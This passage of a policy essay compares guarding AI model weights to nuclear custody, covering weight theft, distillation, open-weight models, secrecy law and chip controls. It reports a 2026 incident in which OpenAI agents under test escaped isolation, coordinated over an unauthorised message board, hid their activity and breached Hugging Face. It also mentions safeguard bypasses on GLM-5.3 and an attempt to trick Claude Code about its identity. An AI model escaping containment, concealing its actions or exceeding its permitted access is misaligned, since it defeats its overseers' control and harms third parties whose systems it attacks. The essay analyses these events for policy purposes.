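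The atomic programme also had secrets that could be copied. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb. No plutonium had moved, so an inventory would have found nothing missing. But the scarcity of plutonium limited the damage, because the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and extract its own, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949. A thief who has a model's weights also needs chips to run them, but far fewer than it took to train the model, because the file already contains the results of the training.

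A stolen file is also harder to recover than stolen plutonium. If the police find the stolen 8 kg of plutonium, the thief no longer has it, and they can weigh it to see whether they have all of it. If they seize the engineer's drive, they have one copy and cannot tell from the drive whether others exist. Even an engineer who regretted the theft and handed everything back could not prove that no copies remained. A court can order a company to delete a file and send auditors to check, which provides some assurance if the company has a reputation and assets to lose, but very little if a foreign intelligence service has the file.

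Recall fails for the same reason. A carmaker can recall faulty cars because it knows roughly where they are and each owner has only one to bring back. Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

A stolen model loses some of its value over time because newer models overtake it, often within months. This matters if the thief is a competitor who wants to catch up, but less if the model can help somebody make a dangerous virus, since it will still be able to do that in ten years.

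### What it takes to guard the weights

A custodian who may never learn of a theft, and cannot reverse one, has to prevent every attempt. In 2024 researchers at RAND proposed five security levels for the weights of advanced models, numbered SL1 to SL5. As AI Frontiers describes them, SL1 protects against amateurs and against untargeted attacks by more capable groups. Each higher level protects against attackers with more skill, more money and a stronger interest in the particular target. SL5 protects against the best cyber-espionage organisations in the world, which can have more than a thousand staff and spend years on one operation. Sella Nevo, the lead author, says a project would need SL5 only if keeping such an organisation out were critical.

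An attacker of that size would combine hacking with other methods. While its hackers probed the network, its recruiters could approach employees at every level of the company. Other specialists might tamper with equipment before it reached the data centre, or measure the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions to learn about the model inside. If all this failed, the attacker could try to break into the building. Manhattan Project security officers would have recognised the recruiters and the burglars, but network attacks are new, and they let a thief work from another continent.

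The defences that AI Frontiers describes are expensive but mostly familiar: thick walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection, and rooms where nobody may carry a phone. After Edward Snowden took classified files from the National Security Agency, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. Staffing such a site may be harder than building it. A standard US government background check can take months or years, and by one count nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, expected engineers to join a startup rather than live in rural North Dakota.

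Nevo replies that most work in a laboratory does not require permission to read the full weights, so only small groups would have to follow the strictest rules. This seems right for research. A company could keep the file on a few machines and let its scientists send jobs to them, much as the AEC let its contractors run plants without owning the product. The argument is less convincing for a company that also sells the model to the public.

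A large hosted service runs copies in many data centres, each with its own administrators, repair staff and suppliers. Suppose there are 20 sites, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one site leaks is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

In practice the sites are not independent, because they run much of the same software and one flaw may open them all. Moving bombs to 20 storehouses also creates 20 places to rob, but each holds only some of the bombs, whereas a thief who robs any one data centre gets the whole model.

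The service also has to send out a lot of data. A thousand-token answer is about 4,000 characters, or 4 kilobytes. If customers receive 100 million such answers a day, the company sends out 400 gigabytes of text daily, which adds up to the size of the one-terabyte file in two and a half days. The company can still limit the traffic from individual machines and look for transfers that do not resemble answers. But it can't simply restrict all outgoing traffic, because that traffic includes the answers customers pay for.

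Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody can reliably connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker cannot extract the weights through the connection. Researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by querying it, and a competitor can also train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. By contrast, Nevo said, decades of trial and error have shown that people can use a cryptographic key 100 million times without revealing it, and AI systems have not yet had that testing.

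Outsiders have begun to examine some of the developers' precautions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company. They assess whether its models behave as intended, how well its safeguards work and whether its monitoring would catch a problem. The assessors have a secure workspace on the premises, and the company has agreed procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

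Outsiders can publish a finding that a model deceives its users. They would have more trouble publicly assessing whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the model's weights, because publishing a security weakness would help thieves exploit it.

### A model delivered by hand

The closest case so far to the physical handover of a bomb is OpenAI's delivery of model weights to Los Alamos. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on the Venado supercomputer. Researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the partnership on 30 January, and the weights arrived in briefcases that May.

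This is about as good as custody of a single copy can be. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet, and its staff have long experience of keeping secrets. Keating saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes there, holding nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network. Inside the laboratory, staff could account for their copy of o3 much as they account for a sealed container.

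But the delivery added another place from which somebody could steal o3. A thief would presumably have tried OpenAI's public service, with all its connections, before Los Alamos. The isolation probably protected the nuclear data that scientists would feed to the model more than it protected the model itself.

Isolation also disrupted the laboratory's research. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that Venado, in its first year, contributed to research on materials, disease and the resilience of the electricity grid. The laboratory had always planned to move the machine to a secure network. Keating writes that the move cut off a number of research projects, and that this is one big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one of them for less secret work.

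An isolated copy also goes out of date. OpenAI had released o3's successor, GPT-5, to the public three weeks before the laboratory announced that it was running o3. The laboratory could arrange another delivery, but customers with ordinary accounts got the new model without one. A few weeks' delay in receiving an improved bomb design would hardly have mattered.

### When the thing in custody can act

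Guards at an atomic storage site had to keep thieves out and store pieces of plutonium far enough apart to prevent a chain reaction. Physicists could calculate the safe distances in advance, and nobody had to plan for the plutonium trying to escape.

A frontier model can run as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions, such as writing and running programs, without a person approving each one. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). OpenAI had been evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

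The evaluation tested how well the models could hack, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had instructed them to target.

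OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events to a message board that agents used to communicate without authorisation. METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main aim was probably to learn how the evaluation was scored. Croxton reports in *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (2026) that hundreds of agents worked together to escape their isolated environments, and that some disguised what they were doing.

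Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and broke into companies' systems, so one company's carelessness is not a full explanation. The reduced safeguards are a better reason for caution in drawing conclusions from the incident, since OpenAI's customers do not get the model in that state. But a custodian has to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and a thief could also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning stolen weights.

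An agent can do harm outside its boundary without any weights leaving the building, because the model runs on the company's chips while its commands reach somebody else's computers. Someone counting copies of the weights during an attack like the one in July could have found every authorised copy in place.

The custodian's own systems are also at risk. In September 2026 Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive the highest rating for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The systems that guard such a model are largely software, and the model may be better at finding their flaws than the people who built them.

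OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out stricter rules for each stage of a model's life. During research, the most capable models train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company reviews the evidence that a model is safe enough before staff can use it, and again before the public can.

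The rules are a clear improvement, and using strong models to test the barriers is sensible, because people alone might miss what a model would find. But the 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order, and noticing the problem may take much longer. OpenAI also had to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This happened two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which had given the company good reason to be careful.

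A plutonium store that was safe last year is probably safe this year. But each new version of a model may be able to defeat barriers that held the previous one, so the custodian has to check the barriers again for every version. Containment also conflicts with what customers want, which is agents that can browse the web, use other software and work for hours unattended. A developer can't fully test those abilities in an isolated environment.

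### Few copies and no customers

A defender of custody can accept most of this and still reply that it describes commercial models. A government that wanted to hold a model closely could keep two or three copies in isolated buildings, admit only a few hundred users and never give the public access. A thief would then have few places to steal the file from and limited means of getting it out.

The arithmetic supports this. Suppose 1,000 cleared researchers each receive 50 answers of 1,000 tokens a day. That is 200 megabytes of text a day, and at that rate it would take nearly 14 years to send out the one-terabyte file. Even if the custodian allowed ten times the normal traffic, a thief would need well over a year. An employee could still carry the file out on a drive, but two-person rules and searches at the door are long-established protections against that kind of theft.

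So a custodian can guard weights much better than a commercial service does. But withholding a model from customers does not isolate it, as one of the two models in the July 2026 attack was never available to the public. The custodian also has to isolate the model during training and testing, and keep doing so as its abilities improve.

The main objection to keeping a model in a vault is the price. A bomb can deter an enemy while it sits in storage, but a model is useful only when it runs, and most of the people who could use it would be outside the building. Congress paid for the plutonium that the AEC kept under guard, whereas a private developer that locks up its best model gives up sales that would help pay for training it. A government that wanted the model locked up would have to cover that loss, then pay again for the next model, perhaps within the year.

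Restricting access to a model would exclude some people who are trying to protect themselves. OpenAI argues for giving advanced AI to cyber defenders during what it expects to be a brief period when they can gain an advantage. The company has an interest in selling to them, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A hospital without access to a model can't fix the software flaws that the model would have found, and an attacker using a different model may find them first.

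A developer can compromise by serving only selected organisations, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. This excludes most customers, including most malicious ones, while giving some defenders access. But each selected organisation needs either a connection to the model or its own copy in a building that somebody has to guard.

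## How capability spreads when no file is stolen

A custodian could secure every copy of the weights and still fail to contain the model's capabilities. Competitors can train their own model on its answers, download a slightly weaker one that somebody else has published, or develop the same abilities independently, all without a copy going missing from the custodian's records.

### Learning from the answers

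Distillation applies the ordinary training procedure to text that another model wrote. Engineers call the model that supplies the text the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. They send the teacher a prompt, x, and collect its answer, a series of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. Then they adjust the student's weights to reduce the error

L = −[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + log q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

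where q is the probability that the student gave to each token the teacher produced. After enough prompts, the student's answers resemble the teacher's, although its makers have never seen the teacher's weights.

Distillation is cheap because finding good answers takes much more work than copying them. To teach a model to solve hard programming problems, a developer may let it make thousands of attempts and reward the ones that pass a test. A distiller pays only for a successful attempt. Suppose a distiller collects 10 billion tokens of answers and uses them to fine-tune a model with 100 billion weights. At six operations per weight per token, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of what it takes to train the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, the answers cost $200,000.

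Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling another company's model is disputed. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. In it, they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, and they describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

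Moonshot is accused of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. StepFun is accused of using nine Claude and GPT models to improve its own model's coding and agentic performance. MiniMax allegedly used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software work and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

American providers restrict access from China, so companies there go through cloud services, resellers that hide who the user is, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another.

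Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 was already available by January 2025. The agencies may have conflated several versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so anyone could query it without a proxy.

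The central claim is still credible. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both made similar accusations earlier in the year, though as competitors they are not neutral. But "billions of tokens" is too imprecise to show how much of any model's ability came from distillation.

A distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, mostly gains the abilities its makers ask about. DeepSeek, for example, allegedly targeted reasoning, legal work and the functions a model needs to act as an agent. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios reports that he also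 wrote in the memorandum that they appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. Both statements can be true if a distilled model does well on popular tests and worse on unfamiliar work.

The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Kratsios warned that distillers can deliberately remove them. Some dangerous knowledge transfers poorly, because a teacher that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses gives the student no answers on the subject to learn from. Programming ability transfers more easily, because a provider can hardly refuse to answer programming questions, and a model that programs well has much of the skill needed to break into computers.

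NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and exchange information with cloud companies and resellers. This should catch careless distillers, but a patient one who spreads requests over three months and many accounts is harder to detect. If a service produces 100 million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, the 10 billion tokens in the example are a tenth of one day's traffic and about 0.1 per cent of three months' traffic.

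The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. But some suspects are innocent. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 990 distiller accounts and about 100,000 others, so roughly 99 in every 100 accounts receiving worse answers would belong to innocent customers. A provider could investigate further before altering any answers, but the advisory says distillers have software for detecting this sort of countermeasure.

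In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Uren doubts that the government's plans will frighten Chinese laboratories. Providers can make distillation slower and more expensive, which is worth doing, but they can't rule it out unless they stop selling their models' outputs.

### Models that anyone can download

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days an open-weight model took to match a score that a proprietary model had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

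The gap seems to be wider for hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.AI's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It has since tested newer models on three simulated networks with stronger defences. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi, whose weights Moonshot published in November, with Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June, suggesting a gap of about five months. Neither model completed the institute's hardest test.

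These figures probably understate the leading developers' lead, because they measure from a closed model's release, and the developer may have had the model for some time before that. Test scores can also overstate the ability of a model trained with similar tests in mind. Even if the true gap were a year, it would be short by the standards of nuclear policy.

Once somebody has downloaded a model's weights, the developer's safeguards are optional. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that users can get round them by fine-tuning the model or wording requests carefully. Careful wording is apparently enough for GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model.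 They acknowledge that the model's cyber capabilities can also help people defend their systems.

Export law does little to control the spread of published weights, because it assumes a sender, a recipient and a border. If an American company sends closed weights to a customer in Shanghai, the government can require a licence first. If the company posts the weights on a public website, there is no particular recipient to license, and US export regulations generally exclude software and technology that are already public. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. In May it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

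Congress could remove the exemption. Just Security objects that developers would then have to verify each user's identity, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. It adds that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States. An American law would also miss most of its targets, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

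The US government cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a file in Beijing. It could ban American companies from using the file, as some officials were reportedly considering in July 2026, but a criminal gang would ignore the ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says that such bans would not address his most serious concerns. His view carries some weight because he runs Anthropic, which would presumably gain from having fewer competitors. Khawam is more hopeful about export controls, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

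The Chinese government may be reconsidering publication. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts hosted access, so DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep selling that access abroad while the government supervised transfers of the models. In July, officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

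So far these are signs of caution more than retreat. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't publish the weights until November, so for a while customers could use the model but not copy it. It still published them, even though the draft controls had already come out. The draft also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports and excludes technology that is already public. China's government can influence what its companies publish next year, but it has no more power than America's over files people have already downloaded.

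### Independent development and the Soviet test

A competitor may be able to build a capable model without another model's answers or weights. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. NSA, CISA and FBI call it misleading because it also leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The full cost was certainly higher, but developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip.

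Annual savings compound quickly. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, and compute itself becomes 30 per cent cheaper each year, the cost falls to 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 per cent of the previous year's. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $35 million next year, about $12 million the year after and $4.3 million the year after that. A developer at the frontier may still spend more every year because it is trying to do something new, while followers only have to repeat what it has done.

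Followers also know much of the method. Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design behind most leading language models, in 2017. DeepSeek published an account of how it trained R1 to reason. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. And when a company demonstrates a new ability, its competitors learn that it is possible, so they don't have to spend money finding out whether it is.

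The atomic programme gave away the same kind of information. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and within a week the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how the Manhattan Project had produced its materials. The report left out the engineering details, but other countries could learn from it that both uranium 235 and plutonium were worth pursuing.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending an American monopoly that had lasted a little over four years from the first test in New Mexico. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific a few days later, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. That July, the Central Intelligence Agency had judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test.

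Every American bomb was still in the AEC's custody that September, and an inspector who opened every container would have found nothing wrong. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had saved the Soviet programme perhaps a year or two, and the Soviet bomb was close to a copy of Fat Man, but the Soviets had produced the plutonium themselves.

Britain is a better example of development without stolen secrets. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but the 1946 Act cut off most exchange of atomic information with the United States. Britain then built its own reactors and tested a bomb in October 1952. The American refusal to share information delayed Britain's program, made it more expensive, and probably encouraged Britain to build an independent arsenal.

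Custody was designed to keep American weapons out of unauthorised American hands, and it continued to do so after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The test was not a failure of custody, because nobody had designed custody to prevent a Soviet bomb. It would be a mistake to expect custody of an American model to keep the model's abilities out of foreign hands, since even with plutonium, custody did not stop another country from gaining the same ability. Amodei makes a related point about publishing weights. He most fears an authoritarian government building more powerful models than America's, and whether that government publishes the weights is irrelevant to that danger.

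The bomb was also much harder to copy than frontier AI. The Soviet Union needed four years and the resources of a very large state, and only five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1964. In 2026, a frontier AI developer has several competitors, including companies, within a few months of it.

### Knowledge that was secret from birth

Congress supplemented custody with a separate regime for information. Section 10 of the 1946 Act defined "Restricted Data" as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material, or its use to generate power, except data that the AEC decided it could safely publish. A person who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

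A fact about bomb design becomes Restricted Data as soon as somebody discovers it, even if that person has no security clearance and has never worked for the government. Under ordinary classification, an official has to review a government document and decide to make it secret. Lawyers later called information that is restricted from the moment of discovery "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the original statute, kept the idea.

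The US government tested its atomic secrecy law against the press in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, wanted to show that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb did more to prevent public debate than to stop bombs from being built. He read encyclopaedias, toured weapons factories with official permission, interviewed scientists, and worked out roughly how the bomb used radiation from a fission explosion to compress its fusion fuel. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish his findings and asked the Department of Energy to check a draft for accuracy.

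The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, so the government sued. Its lawyers argued that the law covered Morland's conclusions even if all his sources were public, because he had combined the information correctly.

Judge Robert Warren stopped publication with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He found that some of the article's concepts were not public, though he did not think the article was a recipe for a bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner by steering it away from approaches that fail. Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly ruling for the government would only infringe the right to publish.

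The injunction bound only *The Progressive*. While the magazine appealed, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A small Madison paper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article came out in the November issue. The appeals court never ruled, so it is still unclear whether the Constitution allows the government to apply "born secret" to a private citizen's own work.

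### Whether weights could be born secret

The Restricted Data regime is a closer precedent for controlling weights than custody of bombs is. Weights are information, and the regime applied to information that people could copy, carry in their heads or discover independently. It did not depend on counting anything. It also covered private discoveries, so a developer could not escape it by refusing government money. Congress could write a similar law that restricted the weights of any sufficiently dangerous model as soon as training produced them.

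It would be difficult to define which models are restricted. A diagram of a bomb is plainly about atomic weapons, but a model's weights concern everything in its training data, and the developer finds out what they can do only by testing them. A company might therefore possess a restricted model for weeks before finding out. Much as Morland produced Restricted Data on a typewriter, a hobbyist could unknowingly produce a restricted model by fine-tuning a harmless open-weight one.

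A leak of model weights would also do more damage than a leak of bomb designs. A reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium and an industry, which is why Warren could say what he did about basements. Restricted Data added a second barrier to the scarcity of material. Secrecy would be nearly the only barrier for weights, because they run on chips that anyone can rent.

Free speech is the obvious legal objection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are a harder case because nobody writes them by hand or can read them as prose. A judge might see them as closer to a machine than to an essay. Papers explaining how to train a model, however, are plainly speech.

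Published AI papers make it hard to draft a law against the spread of AI capability, even if the courts allow one. If the law covered only weights, the methods would stay public and a foreign developer could repeat the training. Extending it to methods would restrict university computer science departments around the country, and much of the protected material would already be in print. The AEC had less published work to contend with when it began, because most American research on the bomb had taken place inside a secret wartime project.

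Commercial use is another problem for the custody model. The 1946 definition included the production of power, so private companies had little room to develop nuclear energy. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to let companies build reactors under licence and get permits to see some of the restricted information. AI, by contrast, had commercial customers before any comparable controls existed. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that businesses want open weights so that they can control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it sells the chips those businesses would buy, but the demand is real.

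A competitor can distill a model even if the company offers it only as a hosted service, because distillation means training on a model's answers. A law that restricted the answers along with the model would leave the company with nothing to sell, and one that exempted them would let competitors buy them for training. Congress might restrict only some answers, perhaps those about weapons, but the answers that improve a rival model are mostly about ordinary programming and reasoning.

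### What a few months are worth

Supporters of tighter control can reply that they never expected a permanent monopoly, and that a five-month lead is still useful. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is their best evidence. The company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders, who, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to anyone. The AI Security Institute likewise treats the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without safeguards.

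This is a good argument, and it shows that withholding a model can be worthwhile even when the secret is certain to get out. Its strength depends on what people can do with the extra time. A software company can fix a flaw in an afternoon once someone points it out, though its customers may take months to install the fix. Five months are much less useful against a model that helps people make a virus, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. *The Progressive* injunction gave the government almost six months, but the government could do little with them because it had no way to protect a city from a hydrogen bomb.

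Whoever has the lead also has to keep building better models to stay ahead. A Lawfare essay calls the belief that denial keeps the United States ahead a fallacy. That seems too strong, because denial can still slow rivals, but guarding the file isn't enough to preserve a lead. If a government protected this year's best model perfectly but paused work on the next, that model would be ordinary by the following winter.

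The AEC could store a bomb for years without planning for the day when everyone had one. Protection that lasts only a few months, as it did for Anthropic's defenders from April to September, calls for a different institution. Before a model's abilities spread, someone would have to decide which hospitals, banks and water companies should get help first, and who would pay for the repairs.

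## Chips as a substitute for fissile material

Anyone who steals a model, distils it or builds a rival independently needs chips to run the result, and usually far more chips to train it. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so nobody can copy them onto a drive, and a data centre can detect a theft at its next stocktake. The best case for physical custody is therefore that the government should hold the chips instead of the weights.

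### The case for controlling compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. It is detectable, because large-scale training often needs thousands of chips in one data centre and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable, because officials can measure computing power and check the figures. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating several steps, from designing chips to making the machines that print them.

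An appendix to the paper compares compute to uranium and training a model to enriching uranium. Enrichment runs a fairly common material through a large, expensive plant for months and yields a small product that is far more dangerous than what went in. Training does something similar with text. Ansari adds that both technologies have civilian and military uses and depend on a supply chain with natural chokepoints.

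The comparison between chips and fissile material fails once the first bomb or model is finished. A plant with 1,000 moderately efficient centrifuges, which are spinning machines that separate uranium 235 from uranium 238, needs about a year to turn natural uranium into 25 kg of bomb-grade material, enough for one bomb. Each further bomb takes another year. A training site only has to produce a model once, and the developer can then make a thousand copies in an afternoon. The uranium also ends up inside the bomb, whereas the chips stay in the data centre when the model's weights are copied elsewhere. A government can therefore stop all further bombs from an enrichment plant by closing it, but closing a training site prevents only the next model, not further copies of the last one.

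In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments handle advanced chips much as they handle fissile material, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories, using security features that report a chip's location, and verifying that owners have scrapped obsolete chips. These controls are aimed at terrorist groups and small pariah states. For the great powers, they rely on the threat of sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

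This is closer to the accounting duty of 1948 than to full custody, since the chips would stay with their owners. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want separate protection for the weights, which suggests they do not expect controlling chips to be enough.

### How much compute there is and who has it

AI computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of simple operations each can perform per second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Perhaps 16 million of them were running.

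Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The developers of frontier models often rent their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but the two companies own very little of this hardware. Anthropic has rented a whole data centre from xAI, a competitor. A custodian who took over the developers would therefore get few chips, while taking over the chips' owners would bring in a great deal that has nothing to do with frontier models.

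In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and that the next four, all in the United States, had between 769,000 and 1,019,000 each. Together the five hold about 4.9 million, equal to a quarter of all the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Their share of the current world total is smaller, because that total has grown since.

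Large sites seem to be detectable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 of them, with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch's staff found them using satellite images and building permits, without any power to demand information. The other 56 per cent is harder to locate. Data on China are especially incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

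Attempts to keep advanced chips from particular buyers have had mixed results. American export rules have restricted sales to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. Court documents and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range is fairly secure. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes one smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. The price, equivalent to $50,000 a chip, gives smugglers an incentive to evade the rules.

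The smuggling figures also show that trade records can reveal missing chips, which they could never do for model weights. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The $3.2 billion difference is unaccounted material in almost exactly the IAEA's sense. It could be found without catching a smuggler because physical goods had crossed two borders and officials in the two countries had recorded different amounts.

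The concentrated supply of chips is the strongest part of the argument for chip control, at least for the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Horowitz and Kahn argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that the concentration of chip-making in a few countries is temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and they may be right in the long run.

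### Training a model and running one

Whether custody of chips can stop an activity depends mostly on how many chips that activity needs. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the calculations below use assumed round numbers.

Suppose that training a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is fifty times the threshold of 10²⁵ above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. If the developer keeps it 40 per cent busy for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the number of chips required is

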